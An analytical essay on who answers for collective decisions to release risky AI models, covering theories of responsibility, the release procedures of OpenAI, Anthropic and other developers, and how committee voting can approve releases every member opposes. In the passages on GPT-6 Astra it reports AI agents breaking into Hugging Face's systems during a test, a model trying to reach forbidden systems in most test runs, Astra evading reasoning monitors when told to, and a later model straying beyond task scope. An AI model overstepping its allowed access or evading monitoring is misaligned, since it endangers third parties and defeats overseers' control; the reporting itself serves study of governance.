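# Individual accountability for collective decisions to release risky AI models

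## What it means to hold one person accountable for a group's decision

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models must decide whether to make each model available outside the company, or to a wider group than before. This choice is called a release decision, or go/no-go decision. Some models carry serious risks. For instance, they could help a criminal break into computer networks or an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Safeguards lower such risks but rarely remove them, so someone has to accept the remaining risk, called residual risk, before a release can go ahead. Usually many people across boards, committees and review teams share that decision, which can make it hard to find anyone who answers for the harm a model does.

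A company's shareholders own it and elect its board of directors, which sets the company's general course and can hire and dismiss the chief executive. Many directors have other jobs and meet only a few times a year. A board committee is a small group of directors to whom the full board has given one task, such as overseeing safety or the accounts. An officer is a senior manager, most importantly the chief executive, whom the board appoints to act for the company. A management committee consists of employees, mostly executives, and has whatever powers the chief executive or a company policy gives it. Delegation means giving someone else the power to decide while keeping the right to supervise them and take that power back. Boards delegate nearly everything because part-time directors could not run a large company day to day.

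Suppose a company has built a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Four teams review it: one for hacking, one for biological weapons, one for the model's conduct when it works unsupervised, and one for the security of the company's own systems. The chief executive has promised customers a release date, so the hacking team gets ten days instead of the usual thirty. The team reports no serious danger but notes, on page 19 of its report, that it had no time to test the model together with ordinary hacking tools. A management committee of five votes four to one to recommend release. The chair has read page 19 but does not mention it, and the others have read only a summary. The chief executive approves the release that afternoon. The board, which delegated such decisions to her two years earlier, learns of it at its next meeting. Three months later, a gang combines the model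 with ordinary hacking tools and shuts down the computers of eleven hospitals, and patients die.

Everyone involved can cite a true fact to argue that somebody else decided. The head of the hacking team could not approve or block anything, and she wrote down what her team had left out. The other three teams were looking at other dangers. Each of the four who voted yes can point out that the motion would still have passed, three to two, if they alone had changed sides, and that it was only a recommendation. The fifth voted no. The chief executive followed the advice of her experts, and the directors never had a vote.

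### Four senses of "responsible"

By the usual test, a person is causally responsible for an outcome if it would not have happened but for something they did or failed to do. The chief executive meets this test because the release needed her approval, and the gang meets it too. Blame does not follow automatically. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), a study of organisational disasters, the political theorist Dennis Thompson distinguishes being one causal factor among many from being what people cite as "the cause". Singling out the cause requires a further judgment about what someone in that position ought to have done.

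A person is morally responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it in a way that makes praise or blame appropriate. Below, "responsibility" on its own means moral responsibility. On the standard view, which Thompson adopts, the person must have been a cause of the outcome and must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. The chair, who knew about the missing test, has a weaker claim to ignorance than the colleagues who read the summary, though those colleagues may have to explain why they relied on it.

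Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only supplying information. When power is delegated, whoever receives it is accountable to whoever gave it, so a chief executive is accountable to the board even if she has done nothing wrong. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, likewise allow that a person who did not directly cause a harm may be accountable for it because of their place in the hierarchy, their ability to explain what happened, or their ability to pay.

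Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm, or exposure to punishment for a harm or for breaking the rules. A court might order the company to compensate the families without deciding which employee was at fault. A person's share of the liability need not match their share of the moral responsibility. Thompson (2004) holds in *The Problem of Many Hands* that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a correspondingly larger share of the compensation.

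Other writers distinguish different senses of the word. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose scheme *Hart on Responsibility* examines, kept a causal sense and a liability sense but added role-responsibility and capacity-responsibility. The fourfold division used here helps distinguish the people in the invented company. For example, the head of the hacking team may be partly responsible for the deaths, but she answers to her own manager and has no dealings with the board.

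### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) named this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's policy that it is hard, "even in principle", to ascribe moral responsibility for it to any one of them. On this view, an investigator with every email the invented company ever sent could establish exactly who did what and might still find nobody whose own act seemed large enough to match the deaths.

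The problem gets worse over time. In *Public Accountability*, Bovens (2005) points out that committee members come and go, newcomers follow what they take to be existing practice, and people often leave before their ideas take effect. He calls the result an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The habit of sending committee members a summary could easily be one of those traditions, with nobody left who remembers choosing it.

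Thompson nonetheless believes that investigators can take the search for responsible individuals much further than they usually do, and he argues for this by rebutting excuses. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in large organisations, because people are replaceable. But the excuse shifts responsibility to the replacement, who can make the same excuse, as can everyone after that. If it is valid for one person, nobody is responsible. Following Hart and the jurist Tony Honoré, Thompson therefore amends the causal test so that an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other act sufficient for the outcome. If any one of the four yes votes is set aside, the outcome needs all three of the others. By this test, all four voters are causes, although the test does not measure how much each contributed, which theorists have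 built formulas to do.

Ignorance excuses only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who didn't foresee a particular mistake is still not excused if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when people have strong reasons to finish fast. The chief executive had never heard of page 19, but she could have guessed that a team with a third of its usual time would leave something out. Executives who say they had no choice usually mean that their options were unpleasant. The chief executive could have kept her date and released the model to only a few trusted customers.

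Describing the outcome narrowly also makes it easier to hold individuals accountable. Thompson's example is the 2010 explosion of a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. On a strict test, perhaps no individual caused the environmental harm as a whole. Yet particular managers were at fault for approving riskier pipes and casings than those their company's standards required, and particular supervisors were at fault for ignoring warnings about key equipment.

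Thompson argues that the individual faults, even when added together, fall short of the harm. Others have gone further. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, describe the philosopher Philip Pettit's "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. They think that such conclusions are drawn too quickly and owe more to method than to the facts. One reason to agree with them is that blame need not be divided among the people who share it. If two people murder a third by pushing him off a bridge together, each is fully to blame. The shortfall looks more troubling where, as on the rig, most of the faults were ordinary carelessness and the harm was enormous.

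The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the argument to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate her four levels of many hands. First, companies produce software with no one person in charge of all the development decisions. Second, separate groups within a company write separate parts, and some parts come from outside. Third, the finished system depends on other systems, which may be unreliable. Fourth, hardware is combined with software, so it can be hard to tell which failed. Nissenbaum listed three further barriers to accountability: people tend to treat "bugs" as inevitable, they tend to blame the computer, and the industry owns its software while disclaiming liability for it.

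Machine learning involves even more people. Different people choose the data, define the task, train the model, test it and monitor it afterwards, and many builders start from a model that another company trained, which was also the work of many people. Even so, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through all these contributions as a solvable technical problem.

They were concerned mainly with how systems come to be built. A release decision is an easier case in one respect, because it has a date and somebody approved it. But there is still the gap that Nissenbaum saw between where a harm starts and where people make decisions. In the invented company, most people with a vote did not know about the missing test, which was known mainly to people who had no vote.

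### The company, the person at the top, or each by contribution

One response is to hold the company to account and leave its people alone. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, sets out the advantages: nobody is blamed unfairly, and the organisation is best able to pay compensation and reform itself. Outsiders also don't have to find out who did what. But if only the company is responsible, the member who voted no and the chair who kept quiet are either both guilty or both excused. A fine may also fall on shareholders and staff who had nothing to do with the model, and Bovens adds that organisations do not automatically adopt outside norms and tend to put other objectives first. Thompson accepts fining companies but objects to holding only the company responsible.

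Holding the person at the top accountable is clear, since everyone knows in advance who that is. But information passes through many people on its way to the top, and it arrives late or incomplete. Thompson also observes that leaders who publicly "take responsibility" typically suffer little for it, at least in politics, and that their doing so often ends the search for anyone else responsible.

Leaders can also blame their subordinates. After investigators found that Volkswagen had fitted cars with software to cheat emissions tests, the head of its American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers were at fault. *Principals, agents and passing the buck* (London School of Economics, 2021) recounts that a *New York Times* investigation later revealed that the engineers had sought approval from top management from the beginning. Holding leaders accountable therefore works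 badly unless outsiders can find out what those leaders knew.

The remaining approach is to judge each person by what he or she contributed. Bovens considers this by far the most morally adequate approach, and compares it to a medical tribunal examining one doctor's part in an error. Only this approach distinguishes the chair from a member who dissented. It also takes the most work, because it requires a detailed account of what each person knew and did, and it assumes that people were free to act on their own judgment. Bovens doubts that they always are, given hierarchy and the pressure to conform, and wants channels for whistle-blowers as well.

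Bovens also mentions the possibility that any member may have to answer for everything the group did. In a large organisation, this is plainly unjust to a junior employee who only processed data. Bovens allows it for small bodies of equals, such as a cabinet, and a committee of five is about that size. Under this rule, voting no would not be enough to excuse the dissenter, so she would have reason to resign or take her objection to the board.

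### Deterrence and fair blame

One reason to hold individuals accountable for a release is that they may be more careful if they expect to answer for it. The other is that the people at fault should bear the blame and the others should not. These two reasons can justify holding different people accountable.

In the invented case, the chair deserves the most blame, because he knew about the gap and said nothing. If the aim is deterrence, the chief executive is the person to hold accountable, because she set the date and could have moved it. It would be unfair to punish her for the deaths as if she had read page 19. But if she had known in advance of a rule that she would lose her job over a disastrous release, she would have had a strong reason to ask what the reviewers had missed. If the chair has since retired, he deserves just as much blame, but punishing him can improve future releases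 only by warning his successors.

Fairness also affects deterrence. Thompson argues that incentives work less well when they are attached to things people could not reasonably believe they were responsible for. A case Bovens cites supports this. Derek Lewis, who ran the British Prison Service, met almost all the targets in his contract but lost his post after a politically sensitive escape by IRA prisoners. Bovens treats this as an example of standards that emerge only after the fact, and such standards could not have guided anyone beforehand.

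Expecting to have to justify a decision can also make it worse. Bovens describes a 1978 experiment by the psychologists Adelberg and Batson, who asked people to divide too little scholarship money among needy students. Those who expected to have to justify their choices gave everyone roughly the same amount, which left most students with too little to continue their studies. Those who expected no scrutiny gave the neediest enough and the rest nothing. A later review by Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability prompts self-critical thinking mostly under special conditions, such as when people learn of it before they form an opinion and the audience cares more about how they decide than about the result. Dividing scholarship money is very different from releasing an AI model, but a public that has just seen hospitals shut down will care more about the result than about how the decision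 was made.

Even someone who cares only about prevention, not punishment, needs to know who did what. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 concentrated mostly on prevention and declined to assign individual blame. One of its chairmen later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks the decision not to assign blame weakened the commission's recommendations. The commissioners wrote that "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it, so a reader could not tell which jobs needed to change.

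Thompson proposes appointing named people to oversee the process and correct it, with enough independence and knowledge to do so. In the invented company, one person's job might be to check that every review team has the time it needs. If she lets a ten-day test through, she is at fault for that specific failure, and she knew beforehand that she would be. Blaming her is then both fair and useful as a deterrent, though Thompson concedes that the remedy adds yet another person to the process.

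## Who decides on a release at the leading AI companies

In the invented company, a committee recommended the release and the chief executive approved it. The largest AI developers divide the decision in much the same way. Each publishes a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, the safeguards it expects to need and, with varying precision, who makes the decision. A framework is the company's own description of its rules, and it can't show whether people followed them.

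### OpenAI's written procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It defines two levels for each. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while one at the Critical level opens up an unprecedented route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

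Staff first run automated tests and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG judges whether the model has reached either level. If the tests leave doubt, it can ask for slower evaluations, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies run by outsiders. For a model that has reached a level, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the residual risk, and any notable limitations in the information. In the invented company, the missing test on page 19 would belong among those limitations.

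The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose conditions under which they would be good enough. OpenAI asks it to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

All of this is advice to one person, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, whom OpenAI calls "OpenAI Leadership". That person makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk, and can do so without the SAG taking part. OpenAI explains that the SAG has no power to "filibuster", meaning to hold up a release by never finishing its review. A separate fast-track procedure already covers emergencies, so the rule seems to matter mostly for ordinary releases, where a chief executive with a launch date might not want to wait.

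The chief executive or designate also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. On a literal reading, the chair could send up a recommendation to release even if six of seven members thought the safeguards were too weak. The framework doesn't require the group to vote or to record who disagreed. Those six would also know that their reappointment depended on the person they were advising. However, a chief executive who picked the advisers would have little ground to blame bad advice afterwards.

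Besides advising, the SAG makes two kinds of decisions. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm could happen, and it has the final say on whether a borderline case falls under the framework. If it decides that an update to an existing model does not, the framework requires no reports or go/no-go decision, so such a ruling could matter more than many of the group's recommendations.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above the chief executive. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The SSC can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This power is much weaker than a duty to approve releases, because a release goes ahead if the directors say nothing.

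OpenAI chose an internal advisory group whose recommendations don't bind the chief executive. A company could give its advisers more power. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists the choices it would face: what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has. A group whose decisions were binding could stop a chief executive from rushing a release. It would also make it harder to tell who was responsible, because a release would need the consent of several people, each of whom could blame the others.

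### What OpenAI writes down

OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the SAG and the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, also requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk. The justification has to include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. After an accident, this could help an investigator check whether anyone had foreseen the conditions that arose.

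Neither document requires naming the person who accepted the risk. The later one assigns legal responsibility to companies within the OpenAI group and refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release.

These rules may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the framework no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. The *Financial Times* had just reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which the company disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The rewrite does not appear to have changed who decides. OpenAI assessed its next model under the existing framework on 1 September (OpenAI, 2026, *Path to Astra*), and still linked to its April 2025 announcement of that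 version.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still describes the SAG as an advisory body and the SSC as an oversight body. In 2025 OpenAI made the SAG responsible for reviewing every release that the framework covers, but the November post says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. This may be loose drafting, since the post also deals with training and internal use. If it is deliberate, the SAG now has a smaller role in the process.

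### How OpenAI cleared one model and withheld the next

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first model the company placed at the Critical level, for hacking. That July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody was monitoring the model involved. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist attributed this to the company having underestimated what the model could do.

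On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of results. It delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections, and on 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical level and that the safeguards were good enough for release. The release began two days later with selected organisations, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

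The 2025 framework gave whoever made this decision little guidance. It called for OpenAI to stop developing any Critical model until the company had specified what safeguards would be enough, but the framework itself did not specify them. OpenAI therefore had to set the standard and judge Astra against it, apparently within the same few weeks.

OpenAI published a good deal of its evidence. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, without the public product's safeguards, Sol tried to access forbidden systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

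OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed a worse result. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and Astra was less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in that reasoning. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The new model was therefore better behaved but harder to monitor, and somebody had to decide that this trade-off was acceptable. OpenAI wrote "we believe" when it announced that the safeguards were sufficient, and named nobody. If the company followed its own framework, its chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated made the decision.

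The SSC's contribution is less clear. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, writes that the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. Under the framework, however, the chief executive makes that decision. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who joined the committee six days after the release, describes its role as "overseeing risk management" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026).

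The accounts are consistent if "final say" means that the committee could have stopped Astra. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the SSC, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. On that reading, the SSC may have cleared Astra simply by not objecting. Neither of OpenAI's two announcements mentions a committee vote. A director who studied the monitoring results and let the release proceed made a judgement and shares responsibility for it. A director who heard a short briefing mostly relied on other people, and would have to explain why that was reasonable.

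American officials also looked at Astra before its release, under an arrangement that can give them access to a model for up to 30 days. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, Altman stressed that taking part was voluntary, and the White House has not published the terms. OpenAI kept the final decision on the release.

Later in September, OpenAI withheld its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quote in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the problem was the model's failure to stay within the scope of its tasks. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developers' conference.

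Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the company sets an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026). RedState, a conservative news site, also describes GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that OpenAI's own safety team wouldn't clear. The team may have objected, but under the 2025 framework no safety team can refuse clearance. It can report unfavorable findings to the SAG, and the SAG can recommend against release, but the chief executive or a designate has to agree. In November OpenAI again used "we" when it explained that it holds back models like this one if it needs more time to meet its standards.

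According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, Jain had also joined Amelia Glaese, a vice president who oversees safety work, in briefing reporters on the first Astra's safeguards. Explaining a decision to journalists is valuable, but it is not accountability in Bovens's sense unless someone can impose consequences. It also tells the public little about who made the decision.

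Not knowing who made the decision matters even when the decision was cautious. If the SAG advised against GPT-6.1 Astra and Altman gave up a launch on the eve of his own conference, both deserve credit, and safety staff at other companies could cite the case. If Altman wanted to go ahead and the SSC stopped him, that would be the best evidence so far that the committee has real power.

Outsiders may soon learn more about the evidence behind release decisions. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. It can't publish what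 it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The assessors gather and test evidence, but people inside OpenAI still decide whether to release a model.

### Anthropic's two approvers

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, assigns the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026), which sets out this arrangement, took effect on 8 July.

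Anthropic's specialists first assess the catastrophic risks from its models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) receive the report and the criticism, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans for release or further development that depend on it can go ahead. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees can elect some of Anthropic's directors.

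Sending the criticism along with the report is a good rule. If a colleague in the invented company had objected to the missing test under Anthropic's procedure, the directors would have seen the objection, but only after the decision. Unlike OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's policy has no explicit rule that the board may reverse an approval, although a board can always overrule the officers it appoints.

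Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with every release. If a new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, the company publishes a separate analysis of it. For other models released between reports, the main safeguard is the RSO's duty to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions". Anyone investigating a particular release would therefore need to know whether the two approvers had considered that model or had relied on a report written before it existed.

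The policy does not explain what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve, which would give the RSO a veto. How much the veto is worth depends on who holds the post and who can remove them, and the policy is silent about both. (In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, who was presumably harder to push aside than an ordinary employee.)

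The RSO approves releases, interprets the policy in doubtful cases, and receives reports that someone has broken it. Anthropic has taken some precautions against the conflict between these roles. Staff can report anonymously, they can go to an executive who doesn't answer to the RSO, and at least one recipient of a complaint about the RSO must be a board member.

#### When the board and the trust must approve

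Anthropic also requires both its board and the LTBT to explicitly approve the Risk Report if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to release a model. Marginal risk analysis is Anthropic's term for arguing that a release would add little to the danger the world already faces. The company might argue this if its specialists found that a new model would help a skilled team build a weapon, but that three competitors already sold models that would help just as much.

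Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. This is a company's version of the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which Thompson rejects. The argument is serious, but it is also very convenient for a company that wants to release a model, so it makes sense to take the decision away from the two people who run the process.

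But the policy does not say who judges whether the comparison with competitors played a "major" role. The RSO, who is one of the two executives, interprets the policy, and so would probably be the first to decide in a borderline case whether the two of them need permission. The directors and trustees could object once they received the report, but the model might already be on sale by then.

OpenAI also takes competitors into account. It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions restrict the decision more tightly than Anthropic's do, but they don't require anyone beyond the usual decision-maker to agree.

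#### Records and outside checks

Each Risk Report must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic shares the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading. The report must also consider whether certain past decisions to use powerful models inside the company still appear reasonable, given what has emerged since. Few organisations promise to review their own decisions this way. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to record how individual reviewers voted or advised.

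According to the list of revisions in Anthropic (2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. An outside review is required when a report covers a model capable of automating much of AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Separately, another firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

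The rules change often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so anyone trying to establish who was accountable for a release would first have to find out which version applied at the time.

### Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

The other large developers have published less about who decides on releases. The descriptions below are based on 2025 versions of their frameworks, and later revisions may have changed the details.

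Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the closest to OpenAI's. Staff send their test results and a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of the company's AI governance programme, and those officers or their delegates make the final decision. Staff have to argue in the recommendation that the model's benefits outweigh its residual risk, so an officer who approves the release can't easily claim afterwards that nobody raised the question.

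In Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, research and product teams assess the residual risk, and a leadership team then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the release. A leadership team might have two members or twelve, and the size matters because in a team of two, each member can be asked directly why they agreed.

Google DeepMind most clearly gives the decision to a committee. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that has reached one of the company's danger thresholds can become generally available only after an appropriate governance body accepts the safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. The governance bodies the company has mentioned include its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. A release can't properly go ahead without the approval of a council with that power, so its members are in a different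 position from members of OpenAI's SAG.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned to appoint "risk owners", each responsible for reducing particular dangers. This makes it clear whom to question about a weak safeguard. It is less help in finding out who chose to release the model anyway.

### Whether it is true that nobody decided

| Company | Who prepares the case or advises | Who makes the final decision |
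|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing staff and the SAG | The chief executive or one designated person; the board may reverse it |
| Anthropic | Internal specialists and reviewers | The chief executive and the RSO; the board and LTBT must also approve if comparison with competitors plays a major role |
| Microsoft (2025) | Testing staff | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams | A leadership team |
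| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who write the safety case | A governance body, such as a council |

Under the companies' written rules, most of the groups involved advise, and one or two executives decide. So at OpenAI and Anthropic, the claim that nobody decided is false unless someone broke those rules. In the invented company, the committee can fairly say that it only gave advice, but the chief executive can't.

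She has a better defence in saying that the decision had really been made before it reached her. An executive who approves every recommendation is only signing off on other people's judgement. If Altman has always followed the SAG's recommendations, its members have in practice been making the decisions, or its chair has, if the chair settles what the SAG recommends. A record of how often OpenAI's leadership has overruled the SAG would do much to show who decides, but the company is not obliged to publish one. Still, an executive who could have refused could also have asked what the testers left out.

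A chief executive who can designate someone else to decide on a release may have good reasons to do so, such as a conflict of interest or a week's leave. But unless the company records the handover, even in a single line, an outsider can't tell which of them accepted the risk, and each may later recall that the other did.

When a group actually decides, as at Google DeepMind or when Anthropic has to go to its board and trustees, there may be no single person whose approval was enough. The result then depends on how the members vote and the exact question put to them.

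## How separate majority votes can approve a release that every member opposes

Suppose a company's policy allows a model's release only if the tests are trustworthy, the safeguards are strong enough, and the monitoring is ready. A committee of three decides by question-by-question voting, which means it takes a majority vote on each condition and releases the model if all three pass. Each member doubts a different condition.

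| Member | Tests trustworthy? | Safeguards strong enough? | Monitoring ready? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

Each condition wins a majority, so the policy calls for release. Yet all three members want to keep the model inside the company, because each thinks an essential condition is unmet. The three majorities consist of different people, and no member belongs to all of them. Nobody has lied, reasoned badly or given in to colleagues. Groups may also take risks for psychological reasons, but this result doesn't depend on them.

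The same thing could happen in a committee of five, like the one in the invented company. If two members doubt the tests, two others doubt the safeguards and the fifth doubts the monitoring, the conditions pass 3–2, 3–2 and 4–1, but all five members oppose the release.

Afterwards each member can truthfully say that she opposed the release. This is a weaker excuse than it sounds, since she knew the procedure and could have objected once she heard the vote totals. Whether the committee itself can bear blame for a decision that none of its members supported is a separate, moral question.

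### From courtrooms to a general theorem

Versions of the puzzle appeared in 1922 and 1952, according to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014). The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager made it well known when they found it in courts with several judges and named it the doctrinal paradox. In their example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the contract, and the third accepts only the breach. A majority accepts each point, but only one judge would hold the defendant liable. He therefore loses if the court counts votes on each point and wins if it counts votes on the result.

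In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) argued that neither way of counting is always better. They wanted judges who face the paradox to hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing questions such as whether the result or the reasons matter more. A release committee would do better to choose its method in advance, because members who already know the totals would also be choosing the result when they choose the method.

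In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, the philosophers List and Pettit (2002) showed that the problem extends well beyond courts, and called the general version the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, which has the same pattern as the table above, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, but all three oppose the plan.

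When a release must meet every condition, voting on each condition separately can approve a model that a direct vote on release would reject, but not the reverse. Anyone who consistently favours release accepts all the conditions, so a majority for release is also a majority for each condition. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) makes the same point about a jury.

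That changes if the policy permits a release when either the model is below a danger level or its safeguards are good enough. Suppose one member thinks the model is below the level but has weak safeguards. Another thinks it is above the level but has good safeguards. The third thinks it is above the level and has weak safeguards. Voting on each question separately, the committee finds 2–1 that the model is above the level and 2–1 that the safeguards are weak, so it blocks a release that two of its three members favour.

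#### Real votes

Nobody knows how often this happens. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) says it is unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice. An outsider needs the members' votes on each condition and on the release as a whole to detect it.

Advisory panels to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes vote on separate criteria as well as on the overall judgment. In August 2023 one panel considered a device that treats high blood pressure by disabling nerves around the kidneys. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Circulatory System Devices Panel Meeting* (2023), the panel voted 13–0 that the device was safe and 7–6 that it was effective. It then split 6–6, with one abstention, on whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and the chair broke the tie by voting no.

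This resembles the paradox but has a different cause. Since all 13 had called the device safe, the seven who called it effective accepted both conditions and were a majority by themselves. At least one of them still declined to say that the benefits outweighed the risks. The last question raised something that the first two had left out, which was whether a benefit the panel considered small was worth the risk. A release committee that only works through a list of conditions could miss a question like that. (The panel's vote was advisory, and the FDA approved the device that November, as Healio (2023) reported.)

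Majorities on separate questions can have few members in common. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) examines elections and votes in which few voters supported the winning combination. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed President Clinton's budget and then the North American Free Trade Agreement, but Brams and colleagues found that only 18% of members had voted for both. Passing both was consistent because they were separate laws. But when a release policy requires several conditions at once, support for release depends on how many members think all of them are met.

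#### Why no voting rule escapes at no cost

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered any rule that turns the members' opinions on connected questions into a set of opinions for the group, and they asked three things of it:

- It must work for every combination of opinions, provided each member's own opinions are consistent and complete.
- It must count every member equally.
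- It must treat every question alike, so that the same pattern of support always produces the same answer.

They also wanted the group's opinions to be rational, meaning that the group takes a position on every question, never accepts both a statement and its denial, and accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted. They proved that no rule can meet all these conditions when the questions include two independent statements and whether both are true.

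Suppose three members judge two conditions, that the tests are trustworthy and that the safeguards are strong enough. One member accepts both, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each condition then has exactly two supporters, and so does the statement that they are not both true. A rule that counts members equally and treats all statements alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three.

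If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it has to hold that both conditions are met while denying each of them. Adding one member who accepts both conditions and one who rejects both keeps the counts equal, so the argument applies to every larger committee with an odd number of members. In a committee with an even number, a tie also leads to a contradiction.

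A group can avoid this problem only by giving something up. Majority voting works, for instance, if the members of an odd-sized committee can be ordered from most to least cautious, so that whenever one of them doubts a condition, everyone more cautious doubts it too. The middle member is then on the winning side of every vote. But companies pick reviewers for their different expertise, so the reviewers are likely to doubt different things. Discussion may bring their views closer together, but there is no guarantee.

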